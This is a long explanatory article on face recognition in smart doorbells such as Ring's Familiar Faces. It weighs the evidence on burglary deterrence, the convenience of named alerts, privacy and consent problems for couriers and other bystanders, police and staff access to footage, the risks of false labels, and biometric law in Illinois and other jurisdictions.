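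The newest experiment, *Dynamic defence* (2026), had 125 students play burglars in a virtual-reality neighbourhood with automatic lights, self-closing blinds, a smart-home camera or none of these. The measures changed how far and how long the students walked but did not deter them. Students who face no risk of arrest may not behave like burglars, so the experiment can't rule out a deterrent effect on real burglars.

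WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* (2025) cites a 2020 Urban Institute study that found cameras reduced property crime, especially vehicle theft, but the article doesn't specify what kind of cameras. CREST's *Mapping smart home vulnerabilities to cyber enabled crime*, a British analysis, concluded that smart home technology as a whole was unlikely to affect burglary significantly, but that doorbells and smart locks had some influence because they are easy to notice. If visibility is what matters, a doorbell without face recognition should deter burglars just as well, because they can't see whether it has that feature.

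Public bodies ran the Dutch trials. The city of Almere, the national police, a crime prevention centre and the justice ministry worked together on one, according to the parliamentary answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Dam (CDA) aan de Minister* (2020). Security Management's *Digitale deurbel* reported that burglaries fell in the district that took part. They also fell in Newark's trial areas, but comparison with the rest of that city shows that a fall alone proves little. Snaphaan, in *Onvoldoende bewijs dat videodeurbellen inbraken tegengaan*, considers deterrence plausible but unproven and objects to the police recommending video doorbells to everyone, which he compares to prescribing an untested medicine.

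### Parcel theft and solved crimes

A recording can help after a crime, but police have found this less useful than the advertising suggests. In 2020, NBC News interviewed 40 law enforcement agencies in eight American states that had worked with Ring for at least three months. Boing Boing's *Ring does not fight crime, say cops in 8 states* (2020) reports that 13 had made no arrests from Ring footage and another 13 could confirm some. Three said that easy sharing meant officers spent time on clips of raccoons and quarrels between neighbours. TechRadar's *Your Ring security camera probably won't catch a burglar* reports that none of the 40 had collected data on how useful the partnership was, and only a quarter thought the cameras deterred anyone.

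In 2023, Akron, Ohio, began giving away 460 Ring doorbells in high-crime areas, on condition that residents handed over video if the police asked. By mid-October it had distributed all but six. An Akron police spokesperson, citing detectives, told Undark that Ring footage had not yet directly helped with any specific case. Four months is a short trial, but Ring doorbells had already recorded two shootings in the city in late June, and Undark's article reported no arrests for either.

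Parcel theft is harder still. The criminologist Ben Stickle told Undark that the camera has to be working and well aimed, the owner has to report the theft, the police have to take a report and receive the video, and then somebody has to work out who the thief is. Recognition at home would help with the last step only if the household had already labelled the thief. The police may be able to identify a stranger with their own software, as Consumer Reports points out, but they need only a clear picture for that. Sending parcels to a post office box or another secure address is probably more dependable than any camera.

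### What a named alert adds

The claimed benefits of face recognition are mostly conveniences, and it can provide some that person detection can't. Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from reviewers and camera companies.

Ring promotes muting alerts about recognised residents as a cure for "notification fatigue" but gives no figures. Ipsos I&O's *Nationaal onderzoek percepties slimme deurbellen* (2025), a Dutch survey with focus groups, found that doorbell owners were generally positive and that their only criticisms were the number of notifications and how hard they were to adjust. Person detection alone can't solve this, because it also sends alerts about residents.

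How much muting helps depends on who causes the alerts. If a doorbell sends 30 person alerts a day, 18 of them for residents, and the software recognises residents 80% of the time, muting the residents it recognises removes about 14 alerts and leaves 16. But in the alert log described earlier, passers-by caused 170 of the 280 alerts, and muting the family would not have removed any of those. For a household on a busy street, an activity zone is worth trying first, since it costs nothing extra and may be enough.

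Recognition can tell owners who has arrived without their having to look at the video, which matters most to someone who can't easily check a phone at work. In the Dutch survey, 70% of owners said they had a smart doorbell because they liked to see remotely who was at the door, and 62% because it made them feel safer. These figures can be relevant to recognition, but the question was about doorbells in general, and video alone lets an owner see who is there. One parent in the focus groups already used a camera to check what time the children came home, and a person alert followed by a glance at the clip is enough for that.

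A named alert is also better evidence that someone has come home than a missing alert is that they haven't. If the software fails to recognize a daughter on one approach in five, she will come home without a named alert on about 38 days of a 190-day school year. A parent who relies on the alerts will either worry on each of those days or learn to ignore a missing alert, and then won't notice when she really is late. The software may also confuse siblings who look alike, and show the older child's name when the younger one has arrived.

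When a carer visits, the alert shows that someone reached the door, but not whether they went in or how long they stayed. Carers are especially hard to recognise when they leave because people usually walk away with their backs to the doorbell. A call from the relative, or a smart lock with a separate code for the carer, would be a more direct way to check on the visit.

**Searching by person** is perhaps the clearest advantage. T3's reviewer could select her mother's name and see every recorded visit to water the plants, with the time and a preview of each clip. With person detection alone, she would have had to look through every clip of a person, which at 30 clips a day would mean 420 for a two-week holiday.

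However, a search by name misses visits where the software failed to recognise the person. If a search finds four visits and the software misses one in five, the real number may well be five. An owner who wants to know whether the cleaner came on Tuesday should check Tuesday's unnamed clips before complaining.

**Warning of a particular person.** Consumer Reports gives the example of "an ex you fear might be stalking you". Person detection can't distinguish that person from a courier, but a named alert could warn the owner. Ring and Blink normally require the former partner to appear at the door once before the owner can label them, while Apple does not. A hood or mask may defeat any of these systems, so the absence of an alert doesn't prove that it is safe to open the door.

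**Help for people who cannot see or recognise faces.** A blind person can't check a clip by looking at it, and someone with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see a visitor's face without recognising whose it is. For them, hearing the visitor's name is more than a convenience. Consumer Reports suggests that face recognition in door locks could help people with disabilities, but reports no test with users. Researchers have designed systems for this purpose, including *SafeAccess+* (2021), whose title presents it as compliant with the Americans with Disabilities Act. *SafeAccess+* describes a trade-off between reliability and speed. Higher-resolution pictures make recognition more reliable but take longer to send, and the name is of little use if it arrives after the door is open.

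These users may gain the most from recognition, but they are less able to notice a wrong name. Someone who can't check the picture should still use the doorbell's speaker to ask who is there. A familiar voice may be enough to identify the visitor without face recognition, but a deaf-blind person, or someone who also has trouble recognising voices, would need another way to check.

### Unknown burglars and the generic alert

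A home camera can't name a burglar unless someone in the household has labelled their face. At best, it reports a clear face as unfamiliar, as Google's *Familiar face detection* describes for Nest cameras. A Ring camera sends the same generic "Person" alert for a burglar in a balaclava as for a friend standing in shadow. A Blink camera sends a generic alert even for an unmasked stranger.

The best argument for recognition as a security feature is that silencing alerts about the family may lead the owner to pay more attention to the rest. That is plausible, but burglars would still account for a tiny share of the remaining alerts. Suppose a camera sends ten alerts a day about people it can't name, and the home has the average American risk of one break-in every 50 years. Even if the burglar always passes the camera, only about one alert in 180,000 will be for a burglar. An owner can't treat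 every alert as an emergency, and most owners would soon stop looking carefully.

Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, predicted that "normal" communities with enough Ring cameras and AI would have virtually no crime within a year, according to Pixel Envy's *The Verge Delivers a Bad Article About Amazon’s Ring*. The trials above give no reason to expect that. When Consumer Reports reviewed the subject, none of its ten top-rated home security cameras offered face recognition, so a camera can evidently be good without it.

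### Unlocking doors and disarming alarms

A wrong name in an alert usually confuses the owner only for a moment, but if the system also unlocks the door for people it recognizes, the same mistake can let a stranger in.

ADT, an American security company, uses Nest's face recognition in a service called Trusted Neighbor. The owner picks a dog walker, friend or neighbour and decides when that person may enter. ADT's *Introducing Trusted Neighbor* describes scheduled access and access after an event, such as a water leak or a delivery. As the person approaches, the Nest doorbell identifies their face and a Yale smart lock opens. 9to5Google noted that ADT also wanted to use the feature to disarm the alarm.

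The system in Tom's Guide's *My neighbor unlocked my door using just his face* checks the visitor's face and also requires the visitor's phone to be inside a geofence, an area around the home that the app defines on a map. The owner can limit access to between 1 and 24 hours. Allowing one hour a week means the door can be unlocked this way during only 1 of the week's 168 hours, which reduces the risk.

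The phone check works better for a dog walker, whose phone is normally near the house only when the dog walker is, than for a next-door neighbour, whose phone may be inside the geofence all evening while the neighbour is at home. A brother who looks enough like the neighbour might then pass both checks during an access window. A photograph might also work, because Nest cameras sometimes mistake pictures for real faces. Neither ADT's announcement nor the Tom's Guide review describes a test for this, so a buyer should ask whether a photograph would pass.

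ADT is more cautious in its small print than in its advertising. ADT's *Trusted Neighbor* states that "Familiar face detection is not to be used as definitive identification". Ben Schoon used Nest cameras for a long time and found that they mixed people up, which gives owners a practical reason to take this warning seriously. The Tom's Guide reviewer was enthusiastic about ADT's system after a few weeks, and his partner used it to bring in parcels, but a few successful entries by the right person don't show how often it would admit the wrong one.

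A lock that uses face recognition needs a stricter match threshold than an alert, because admitting the wrong person is worse than occasionally refusing the right one, provided the right person has another way in. A temporary code offers the same timed access without measuring anyone's face. People can share codes, but a code that expires after an hour limits the damage. Recognition is easier to justify for turning on a porch light, where a mistake does almost no harm.

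### False reassurance and monitoring at home

Feeling safer is a benefit in itself, and both the Wilshire Park residents and the Dutch owners reported it. It becomes a risk when it replaces an effective precaution, such as locking the back door. A name on the phone can be particularly reassuring because it seems to show that nothing is wrong, but the owner can't tell from "Tom at Front Door" whether Tom is alone or still has permission to be there.

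A camera can also make people more anxious. Lam Thuy Vo, a journalist who has investigated Ring, told WBUR that owners may develop a compulsion to keep checking, which itself creates fear. In the Dutch focus groups, doorbell owners generally felt unsafe, while feelings were more mixed among people without one. That fits her account, but several owners had bought a doorbell because of burglaries or threatening neighbours, so the fear may well have come first.

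Recognition makes it much easier to monitor people inside the household. An ordinary camera also records a partner leaving at eight and returning at seven, but someone has to find the clips. With recognition, the owner can select the partner's name and see when they came and went. Ring's app also counts a particular person's visits. Muting alerts for that person makes the monitoring less visible, but recordings labelled with their name continue to accumulate.

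Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, said he could imagine "coercive and abusive applications" if adults and children were tracked without their knowledge. Snaphaan asks whether a relationship changes once someone can see everything their partner or child does. Neither gives figures on how often this happens. A parent who wants to know that a ten-year-old is home safely has a much better reason than someone checking up on a spouse, but both can use the same search, and on a Ring system a partner who doesn't own the account can't delete their own profile.

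One parent in the Dutch focus groups had discussed the doorbell with the children, who liked the idea of having it when they were home alone. Before anyone turns recognition on, the household should also discuss who can search the history by name. If a partner or teenager objects, person detection can still alert the household when someone is at the door. The household should decide separately about indoor cameras, because they can record someone's whole day rather than just their arrivals.

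## What recognition means for people who did not choose the camera

The face search an owner uses to check whether the cleaner came on Tuesday works just as well on a courier, a neighbour or anyone else whose face the camera has captured. Most of these people won't know the search exists.

Couriers pass more of these cameras than almost anyone. *Your Face on File* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Amazon has described its drivers as typically making at least 150 stops a day. If one door in ten on a courier's round has recognition switched on (an invented figure) and each camera gets a clear view of her face, she passes 15 such doors a day. If she works a different round each weekday, 75 households will have a faceprint of her by the end of her first week, and she has no way of knowing which ones.

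### From a recording to a history of visits

A doorbell camera without face recognition at one of those homes would record her too. After six months of weekly deliveries, the owner might have 26 clips of her. But if the doorbell records 30 clips of people a day, those 26 are scattered among more than 5,000, and few owners would look for them. With recognition, the owner can select her name and get a list of her clips.

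A list of a courier's visits contains information that no single clip does. It could show that she comes on Wednesdays at about two, that she was away for a fortnight in August and that she has recently started coming an hour later. Most owners would use this, if at all, to guess when a parcel will arrive. An owner with an unhealthy interest in her could use it to be at the door when she arrives.

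Ring and Blink automatically create an unnamed profile for a weekly visitor, and her visits keep it from expiring. If the owner only becomes curious about her in week ten and adds a name, her earlier visits are probably already grouped under it.

The owner also chooses the label. Ring tells owners on its help page to enter the person's name but mentions no check on what they type, so the same courier could be "Chris" at one house and "Rude courier" at another. Anyone with shared access to the account sees the label in alerts, even if they have never met the courier.

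One household's history still covers only a few seconds at one door each week, and it doesn't show where the courier lives or where she went next. To follow her along the street, someone would have to combine the records of many homes.

### The consent argument

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published the main objection to Familiar Faces shortly before Ring launched it. Written out as steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

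1. A faceprint is sensitive, so nobody should make one without the person's agreement.
2. A camera with recognition switched on makes a faceprint of everyone who comes close enough, before any of them can agree.
3. The owner cannot agree on their behalf.
4. The camera therefore measures some people without the agreement it needs.

EFF supports the first step by contrasting a face with a password or a credit card number, which people can replace after a theft. Different neural networks do produce different numbers for the same face, so a thief who stole only one company's faceprints could not use them directly in another company's system. But Ring's library also contains the face images it uses for recognition, and anyone with suitable software can compute a new faceprint from a picture.

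Recognition software has to measure a face to find out that it belongs to a stranger. A sign at the gate could warn people before they come within range. A friend who reads it could phone the owner and ask them to switch recognition off, but a courier can only walk past the camera or leave without delivering the parcel.

Ring partly concedes the third step. On its help page, it asks owners to notify the people they save, and warns that some laws require explicit consent from visitors before the owner turns the feature on. An owner can do that with a sister or a regular babysitter but, as SmarterArticles points out, not with a courier who hasn't come yet and may come only once. Nor can the owner consent on the courier's behalf, as parents often can for their young children. The courier's employer could ask her to sign a consent form, but her agreement would mean little if refusing meant losing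 her job. Amazon is in an unusual position because it owns Ring and many of the drivers at Ring doorbells are delivering its parcels.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how serious the wrong is. One camera might compare the courier's face with the library, find no match and discard the faceprint within a second. Another might keep it for 30 days in case she returns. Under the strict version of the argument, both are wrong because measuring a face itself requires consent. Under a milder version, only keeping the result is wrong. Ring and Blink currently fail both versions. A company could meet the milder one by discarding every unmatched faceprint at once, but it could then no longer offer owners a list of new faces to name.

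### How well the replies work

A doorbell's recognition history gives a resident more than memory would, because no resident remembers the date and time of 26 deliveries. Defenders of doorbell recognition can fairly argue that a single alert, such as "Chris at Front Door", adds little to a glance out of the window, since anyone on a doorstep is in plain sight and the resident may know the courier's name. But the courier can see a person watching from the window, whereas she gets no notice when a doorbell recognises her.

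Amazon stressed in its letter to Senator Markey that the feature is optional and off by default. But the owner decides whether to turn it on, and the courier loses privacy as a result. *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* (Klosowski, 2026) describes this as a wider change, in which one person's choice of device increasingly determines how much privacy strangers, colleagues, family and friends have. The default does help the courier indirectly, since fewer owners will use a feature they have to switch on. But the default may not be permanent. When EFF asked Ring to promise that Familiar Faces would always be off by default, Ring replied only that customers control whether to turn it on.

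A better reply is that the data stay within one home's library. The owner at number 12 can't look up where the courier went after leaving, and this is the most important difference between a doorbell and a city-wide surveillance system. The protection this gives depends on who holds the libraries. If all 75 households on the courier's rounds used Apple's system, Apple could not combine their face data because it doesn't have the keys. If all 75 used Ring, the libraries would be on the company's servers, and only Ring's design and policies would keep them apart. Fight for the Future's *Tell Google*, a campaign page against recognition on Nest doorbells, makes a related complaint about the thousands of older Nest models that send face data to the cloud.

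Short retention limits protect people unevenly. Ring's 30-day limit on unnamed faces works well for a canvasser who calls once, but a weekly courier restarts it with every visit, so it gives the least protection to the people the camera gathers the most information about.

A courier could ask for deletion, but only from one owner at a time. The Record quoted Senator Markey's estimate that drivers might have to make separate requests at "hundreds or thousands of homes". That is plausible for a courier whose route keeps changing, since at 15 new doors a day she would reach 100 homes in seven working days and 1,000 in about 67. If she repeats the same five daily rounds each week, the number stays at 75, but Ring adds a deleted person to the library again at the next visit, so she would have to repeat all 75 requests every week.

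### Ring's answers and other makers' policies

In November 2025, EFF sent Ring ten written questions, which Ring spokesperson Emma Daniels answered. EFF asked whether Ring would try to obtain consent from anyone besides camera owners and, if not, how it would legally justify processing those people's biometric data. Ring referred EFF to its previous answer, that it expects customers to follow the law and that the app displays a reminder about consent. It gave no legal justification for its own part in the processing. This omission is significant because Ring's servers make the comparison, and EFF argues that a company that collects and stores biometric data may have consent obligations of its own.

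EFF asked Ring whether the feature would be available in Washington state, in the roughly 16 states that require opt-in consent for sensitive data, and in Europe, but Ring didn't say. When EFF asked how far away the software could recognise a face, Ring replied that it had focused on people close enough to the door for the owner to greet them. Its help page now gives distances.

Bystanders have since taken the consent question to American courts. Kimery (2026) reported in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* that Amazon argues, among other things, that the plaintiffs haven't shown that Ring processed their own faces. This is hard for anyone to show without access to the owners' accounts.

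Other manufacturers also leave bystanders' privacy to the owner. Three researchers in Budapest gathered privacy policies and related documents from about 100 brands for *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*. They chose 20 brands for close study based on large market presence, a range of products, sales in both the United States and the European Union, and policies that were stable and easy to find. They read the documents by hand and rated each brand on six subjects. A "partial" rating meant that a policy mentioned a subject but didn't deal with it fully.

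| Subject of the policy | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the product may collect bystanders' data | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Gives bystanders notice and a way to object or seek redress | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Specifies what data the product collects | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains the owner's control over the data | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers storage, security and sharing | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions compliance with major privacy laws | 20 | 0 | 0 |

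All 20 brands got full marks on the four subjects that mainly concern owners, but none did on protection for bystanders. Even a "partial" rating could reflect very little protection. Google Nest got one for telling owners that they might need to display a notice or get visitors' explicit consent, while stating that this was the owners' responsibility, not Nest's. The researchers found nothing in the policy, such as a light or a sound, that would ensure visitors were informed. Of Amazon's two brands, Ring received a "yes" for acknowledging bystanders and a "partial" for protecting them, while Blink received a "no" for both.

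According to the paper's text, only a minority of brands mention non-users' data, but its table shows that 11 of 20 do. In an earlier study by Alshehri and colleagues, which the paper cites, only 2 of 17 manufacturers mentioned bystander privacy. Manufacturers may since have become more willing to admit that their cameras record other people, although the two studies may have applied different standards. The ratings cover only what companies wrote down, so a camera with a clear recording light could still score badly if its policy didn't mention the light.

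### What bystanders say they want

How people feel about someone else's camera depends heavily on their relationship with its owner. In the research that He and colleagues reviewed, temporary visitors and people with no control over the space often felt uneasy about monitoring, while family and friends worried less about what happened to their data. Domestic workers don't fit clearly into either group. A nanny may know the family well and still be unable to refuse the camera, so familiarity is a poor guide to whether she minds it.

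People can't object to a camera they haven't noticed. In *If sighted people know, I should be able to know*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2022) surveyed 90 people with visual impairments, 50 of them completely blind, and 96 sighted people. Respondents imagined 12 situations involving smartphones, smart glasses or security cameras, and said how often they could tell that someone was recording them. In every situation, 70% to 90% of the blind respondents said seldom or never. Among sighted people, 70% to 90% said they could tell at least sometimes, except when the camera was in smart glasses.

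These figures are people's own estimates, and nobody tested their accuracy. The researchers also discarded some answers as low quality, such as those of a visually impaired person who claimed to always notice in all 12 situations. Discarding these answers may have widened the gap, but probably not by much, given its size.

The researchers then interviewed 16 of the visually impaired respondents. Many of their concerns were about awareness, and some felt that sighted people did not respect their privacy. They also sympathised with camera users who had disabilities. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that visually impaired people trying a face recognition app preferred that it recognise only their friends, to protect other people's privacy. These users wanted limits even though blind owners have one of the best reasons to want a named alert. Current doorbells can show only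 friends' names, but they still have to measure everyone else's face.

A sign by the door doesn't help a visitor who can't see it, and an indicator light can be unclear even to people who can see it. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Ahmad and colleagues in which bystanders found it hard to tell whether a device was on or off, even when it had an indicator light. An ordinary recording light also doesn't show whether the camera is recognising faces as well as recording them.

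None of these studies surveyed couriers as a group, so what couriers want is less clear. In *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (2025), Senator Markey's office said that delivery drivers face the greatest threat to their privacy from Familiar Faces. That is a politician's judgement about how often cameras will scan drivers, and it doesn't establish what they want. Some may be glad of a recording that proves they delivered a parcel, though it can do that without a name attached.

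### Access by staff, hackers and the police

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Ring of letting employees and contractors view customers' videos without consent. One employee had spent months watching recordings of women inside their homes, according to *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, an article in the journalist David Pogue's newsletter. Ring paid $5.8 million to settle the case and revised its security procedures, without admitting all of the FTC's allegations. The videos also showed visitors and workers, but *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* notes that when regulators act in such cases, the remedies nearly always go to the devices' users.

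The Information reported that after a meeting in December 2016, Ring gave its employees in Ukraine access to a database of customers' video history. The footage was meant to speed up work on image recognition, so that doorbells could alert owners when a person appeared. Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, told the publication that he didn't recall the meeting and had left the decision to senior managers. Ring's person alerts were therefore developed partly with videos of people who had no say in how Ring used them.

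Under its newer video encryption, Ring deletes its copy of each key after 24 hours, which should leave staff with much less footage to look at. In *Cold TAKE*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) accept that the aim is to reduce how much video the company, and potentially the police, can obtain, but conclude that the encryption still doesn't provide real privacy. It also doesn't affect Ring's face libraries.

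Hackers can get into a camera through a fault in the device or through the owner's account. In 2012 a flaw in cameras from the American company TRENDnet let anyone watch live video without a password, and hundreds of private feeds became public, some from bedrooms and nurseries. Fight for the Future says the factory reset on some Nest doorbells didn't work properly, so previous owners could see the new owner's footage.

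Face recognition increases what an intruder could learn from a single camera account. Without it, someone who broke into the account would have to watch many hours of video to work out who lived there and when they were out. With a library of labelled faces, the intruder could select each resident's name and see when that person came and went. The intruder could do the same for the cleaner and the dog walker, who can't choose the owner's password and may never hear about the breach.

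Police can obtain recordings by asking the owner, by serving a legal demand on the company, or in an emergency. Through Ring's formal system for asking owners, Community Requests, a police department publishes the time, place and details of an incident, and nearby owners can send any clips they choose. Pogue compares it to a tip line and notes that it involves no face recognition. Ring (2026) gives the example of a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, after which seven people shared 168 videos within hours. One of the videos led police to a new witness and helped them identify the suspect's vehicle. This is Ring's own account, but it shows why some owners want to take part, although the people recorded in the other 167 videos had no part in the decision to share them.

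Police with a search warrant can get footage from Ring without the owner's agreement. Siminoff told Pogue that Ring may also provide it in an active, life-threatening emergency. He called such cases very rare but would not say how rare. He also said that Ring had no relationship with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and had never given it data.

Amazon told Markey that Ring notifies the account owner before it complies with a legal demand, unless the law forbids this or there is clear evidence of illegal conduct involving Ring's products. It did not mention notifying the other people in the footage. Amazon also said that Ring cannot give police a live view and doesn't share biometric data through its Neighbors Public Safety Service, which public agencies use to communicate with users of its Neighbors app. When Markey asked whether Ring gives police biometric data by any route,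 voluntarily or under legal process, Amazon answered with a link to its guidelines for law enforcement. An owner can't tell from the letter whether a court order could require Ring to hand over the face library along with the video.

In a second letter to Amazon, Markey (2026) counted 2,161 law enforcement agencies on the public safety service in 2022 and 2,723 in late 2025, a rise of about a quarter.

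There may be footage to hand over even when a camera's owner has no subscription. Pogue describes a kidnapping investigation in which Google's engineers recovered video from a Nest doorbell whose owner wasn't paying for storage. Siminoff said this could not happen with Ring, because its system overwrites deleted videos immediately.

### Search Party, Flock and searches for people

Ring already has a feature that searches many households' cameras at once for missing dogs. When someone reports a missing dog in the Ring app and starts a Search Party, software checks recordings from nearby outdoor Ring cameras for an animal of the same breed, size and markings. If it finds a possible match, it alerts the camera's owner, who can share the clip or ignore the alert. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner extends it. According to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*,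 the feature is available only in the United States, where it works on all of Ring's doorbells and outdoor cameras. A related feature looks for smoke and flames during wildfires.

Search Party is on by default, unlike Familiar Faces. It attracted little attention when Ring introduced it in the autumn of 2025. Siminoff says it reunited more than 100 customers with their dogs in its first 90 days. Ring then advertised it during the Super Bowl in February 2026, with an animation of beams spreading out from house after house. Many viewers thought the same system could search for people. Markey wrote to Amazon that the technology could "just as easily" identify individual people, and EFF warned of a future in which home cameras could identify, track and locate anything.

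A leaked email soon gave the critics more material. 404 Media reported that Siminoff had told staff in October 2025 that Ring had introduced Search Party "first for finding dogs", and that he could foresee a time when such technology would "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Because he mentioned crime, readers took this to mean searches for people. In TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*, a Ring spokesperson replied that the email described long-term potential in broad terms and that Search Party for Dogs "does not process human biometrics or track people".

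The row also drew attention to Ring's plans with Flock Safety, which sells police departments cameras that read number plates. According to Fortune (2026), Flock's software records the time and location of each plate and alerts police when a vehicle matches a "hot list". In October 2025 the two companies had announced that Flock would connect to Community Requests and help verify and log police appeals. Critics feared that doorbell footage could reach ICE through local police departments, some of which share their Flock data.

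Ring and Flock cancelled the plan on 12 February 2026, four days after the Super Bowl. Ring said the work would have taken much more time and money than expected. Neither company's announcement mentioned the public reaction, but given the timing, it probably played a part. Like Ring, Flock Safety said in *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) that the connection never went live and that no customer's video passed to Flock. Community Requests continues with another partner, Axon, the maker of Tasers.

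Discussion of Ring often runs together what its cameras do now, what the company has considered and what its critics expect.

| Activity | Position |
|---|---|
| An owner searches one home's history for a named person | Available to Ring owners with Familiar Faces |
| Software searches a neighbourhood's cameras for a lost dog | Available in the United States; each owner decides whether to share |
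| Police ask owners in an area for clips from a certain time | Available through Community Requests |
| Police obtain one customer's video without the owner's agreement | Possible with a warrant or in a life-threatening emergency |
| Software searches a neighbourhood's cameras for a missing child or a person with dementia | Siminoff had considered it but said in February 2026 that Ring was not actively working on it |
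| Ring finds every camera that has detected one person's face | Ring said "No" when EFF asked in November 2025 |
| Police follow a person across a city in real time through home cameras | A fear of critics, with no evidence that Ring offers it |

EFF asked whether Ring would have the technical capability to identify every camera that had detected a person's face, if police compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this with police. Ring answered only "No", presumably to both questions, and EFF took this to mean that Ring lacked the capability "at least for now". The answer is good evidence about the system as it stood in November 2025, but Ring made no promise in it about later versions.

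Building such a search would probably not require a scientific advance. Ring's servers already hold faceprints from many homes, and if the same neural network produced them all, the software could compare them with one another. This is prevented because Ring keeps the libraries separate (it told EFF that it uses "database isolation") and has no tool for searching across them. Ring could reverse those decisions, or a government might try to make it do so.

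A search of that kind would still miss most people, because it could cover only homes with the right subscription and the feature switched on, and only people who had come within a few metres of the lens. But the courier would appear at door after door, with the time of each visit, so a search across households would expose her movements far more completely than those of most people the police might want to find.

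### Wrong names and suspect labels

A courier is also more likely to be mistaken for someone else, because many cameras compare her face with many stored profiles. Suppose that each of the 75 households has stored profiles of 50 people and that the false match rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one camera identifies her as someone else on her first visit is 1 − 0.9999³⁷⁵⁰, or about 31%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it is about 4%. Nearly all such mistakes would be harmless, such as a false alert that a relative has arrived.

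The mistake is more serious if the other profile belongs to a suspect. If ten of the 75 households had each labelled one person as a thief, the courier's chance of matching at least one of them would be about 0.1% at the higher error rate. Among 10,000 couriers with similar rounds, about ten would set off an alert identifying them as a thief. The risk would be greater for couriers who resemble the suspect in age, sex and background, since software most often confuses people who are alike in these ways.

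An owner can also attach a false accusation to a correctly recognised face. Suppose a parcel goes missing on a Wednesday. The owner sees the courier walking away with a box in the day's clips and renames the courier's profile "Parcel thief". In fact, the box was a return that a neighbour had handed her at the gate. When she comes back the following Wednesday, the owner's phone shows "Parcel thief at Front Door".

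The camera has correctly recognized the same woman. The accusation is the owner's, but the alert makes it look as if the camera established it. The owner's partner, who never saw the original clip, might confront her on the step or call the police. More accurate software would send the false alert more consistently, because it would recognize her more often.

The label can also spread beyond the household. Because Ring's written descriptions include names and go out with shared clips, a neighbour could receive a video of an ordinary delivery with the word "thief" in the text. Owners can share such clips with other users of Ring's Neighbors app, which recently arrived in the United Kingdom. Sampson (2026), in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, asks whether community watch groups there could become extensions of police surveillance.

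From there, the consequences depend on who recognises her. Other households on the round may label her in the same way, and their labels would look like independent confirmation although they all came from one post. Someone may send the clip to her employer, which might take her off the round while it investigates. If the police receive the clip, they have an owner's opinion, a face match and a video, and only the video is evidence of what happened to the parcel.

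She may be the last to find out about the accusation. Only the account owner can change the label, and changing it doesn't remove copies that other people have saved or posted. The full recording might clear her if it shows the neighbour handing over the box. But the owner controls that too, and Ring deletes it when the storage period ends, so she would have to find out in time to ask for it.

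## Checking the law in the United States and Canada

Face recognition rules in the United States come mostly from states and cities, so a doorbell that can name visitors in one state may not be able to in another. An owner, or a visitor who wants to object, can work out most of the rules that apply by answering five questions in order.

1. Where is the camera? The state or province matters most, but some rules also depend on whether the building is a private home or a business.
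2. Does the software make a faceprint? Biometric laws cover measurements of the body that can identify someone. They generally leave ordinary video alone, so an owner who uses only person detection can usually stop here.
3. Who collects the faceprint? The owner switches recognition on, but the company designs the software and may also run it and store the results.
4. Whose consent does the law require? It is usually that of the person whose face the software measures, so an owner who accepts the terms in the app can't agree for a visitor.
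5. Who can go to court? In some places the visitor can sue. In others only a public official can act, and may choose not to.

| Law | Does it reach a doorbell on a private home? | Consent | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Yes | Written, from the person measured | That person |
| Texas | Yes for the company, probably not for the owner | From the person measured | The attorney general |
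| Portland, Oregon, 2021 | Apparently not | None; it is a ban | Anyone a violation injures |
| Washington, 2017 | Doubtful | Notice, consent or a way to prevent commercial use | The attorney general |
| Washington, 2023 | Probably, for the company | From the person measured | That person or the attorney general |
| Opt-in state laws, such as Virginia's | For the company, with gaps | From the person measured | Usually state officials only |
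| Quebec | Yes for the company, less clearly for the owner | Express, from the person measured | Mainly the privacy regulator |

### Illinois

Most of the large American lawsuits over face recognition are brought under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The act covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" and excludes photographs. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) describes its two central duties. Under section 15(a), a private body that holds biometric data must publish a schedule for keeping and destroying it. Under section 15(b), it must notify people and get their written consent before it collects the data. This is hardly possible at a front door, where a courier would have to give written consent before coming within range of the camera.

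Anyone whose faceprint a company collects unlawfully can sue, even without a financial loss. The act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. *Why Ring Disabled Facial Recognition in 3 States*, a blog post from a company that sells cameras, applies the higher figure to every scan. But Illinois amended the act in 2024 so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. If 75 Ring doorbells had measured the courier's face, she could claim up to $5,000 from Ring rather than $375,000. For a popular product, 100,000 such visitors could still claim between $100 million and $500 million in total.

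A case can depend on whether the company or the device's owner has the faceprints. On 30 September 2026 Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, partly addressed this question in *Doe v. Apple*. The case is about Apple's Photos app, which uses faceprints to group pictures of the same person. The two sides agree that Apple published no retention policy for this data and did not get written consent from Illinois users. Apple argued that it neither collected nor possessed any biometric data, and that it couldn't be responsible for data it was unable to read.

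Rosenstengel rejected most of that defence. According to Rijo, she held that Apple controls the encrypted faceprints it syncs to its servers, because it can lock, move or delete them. She left open whether Apple also controls faceprints that stay on people's devices, and whether the faceprints are scans of face geometry at all. She threw out the claims based only on cropped pictures of faces, and refused the plaintiffs' request to find Apple liable without a trial.

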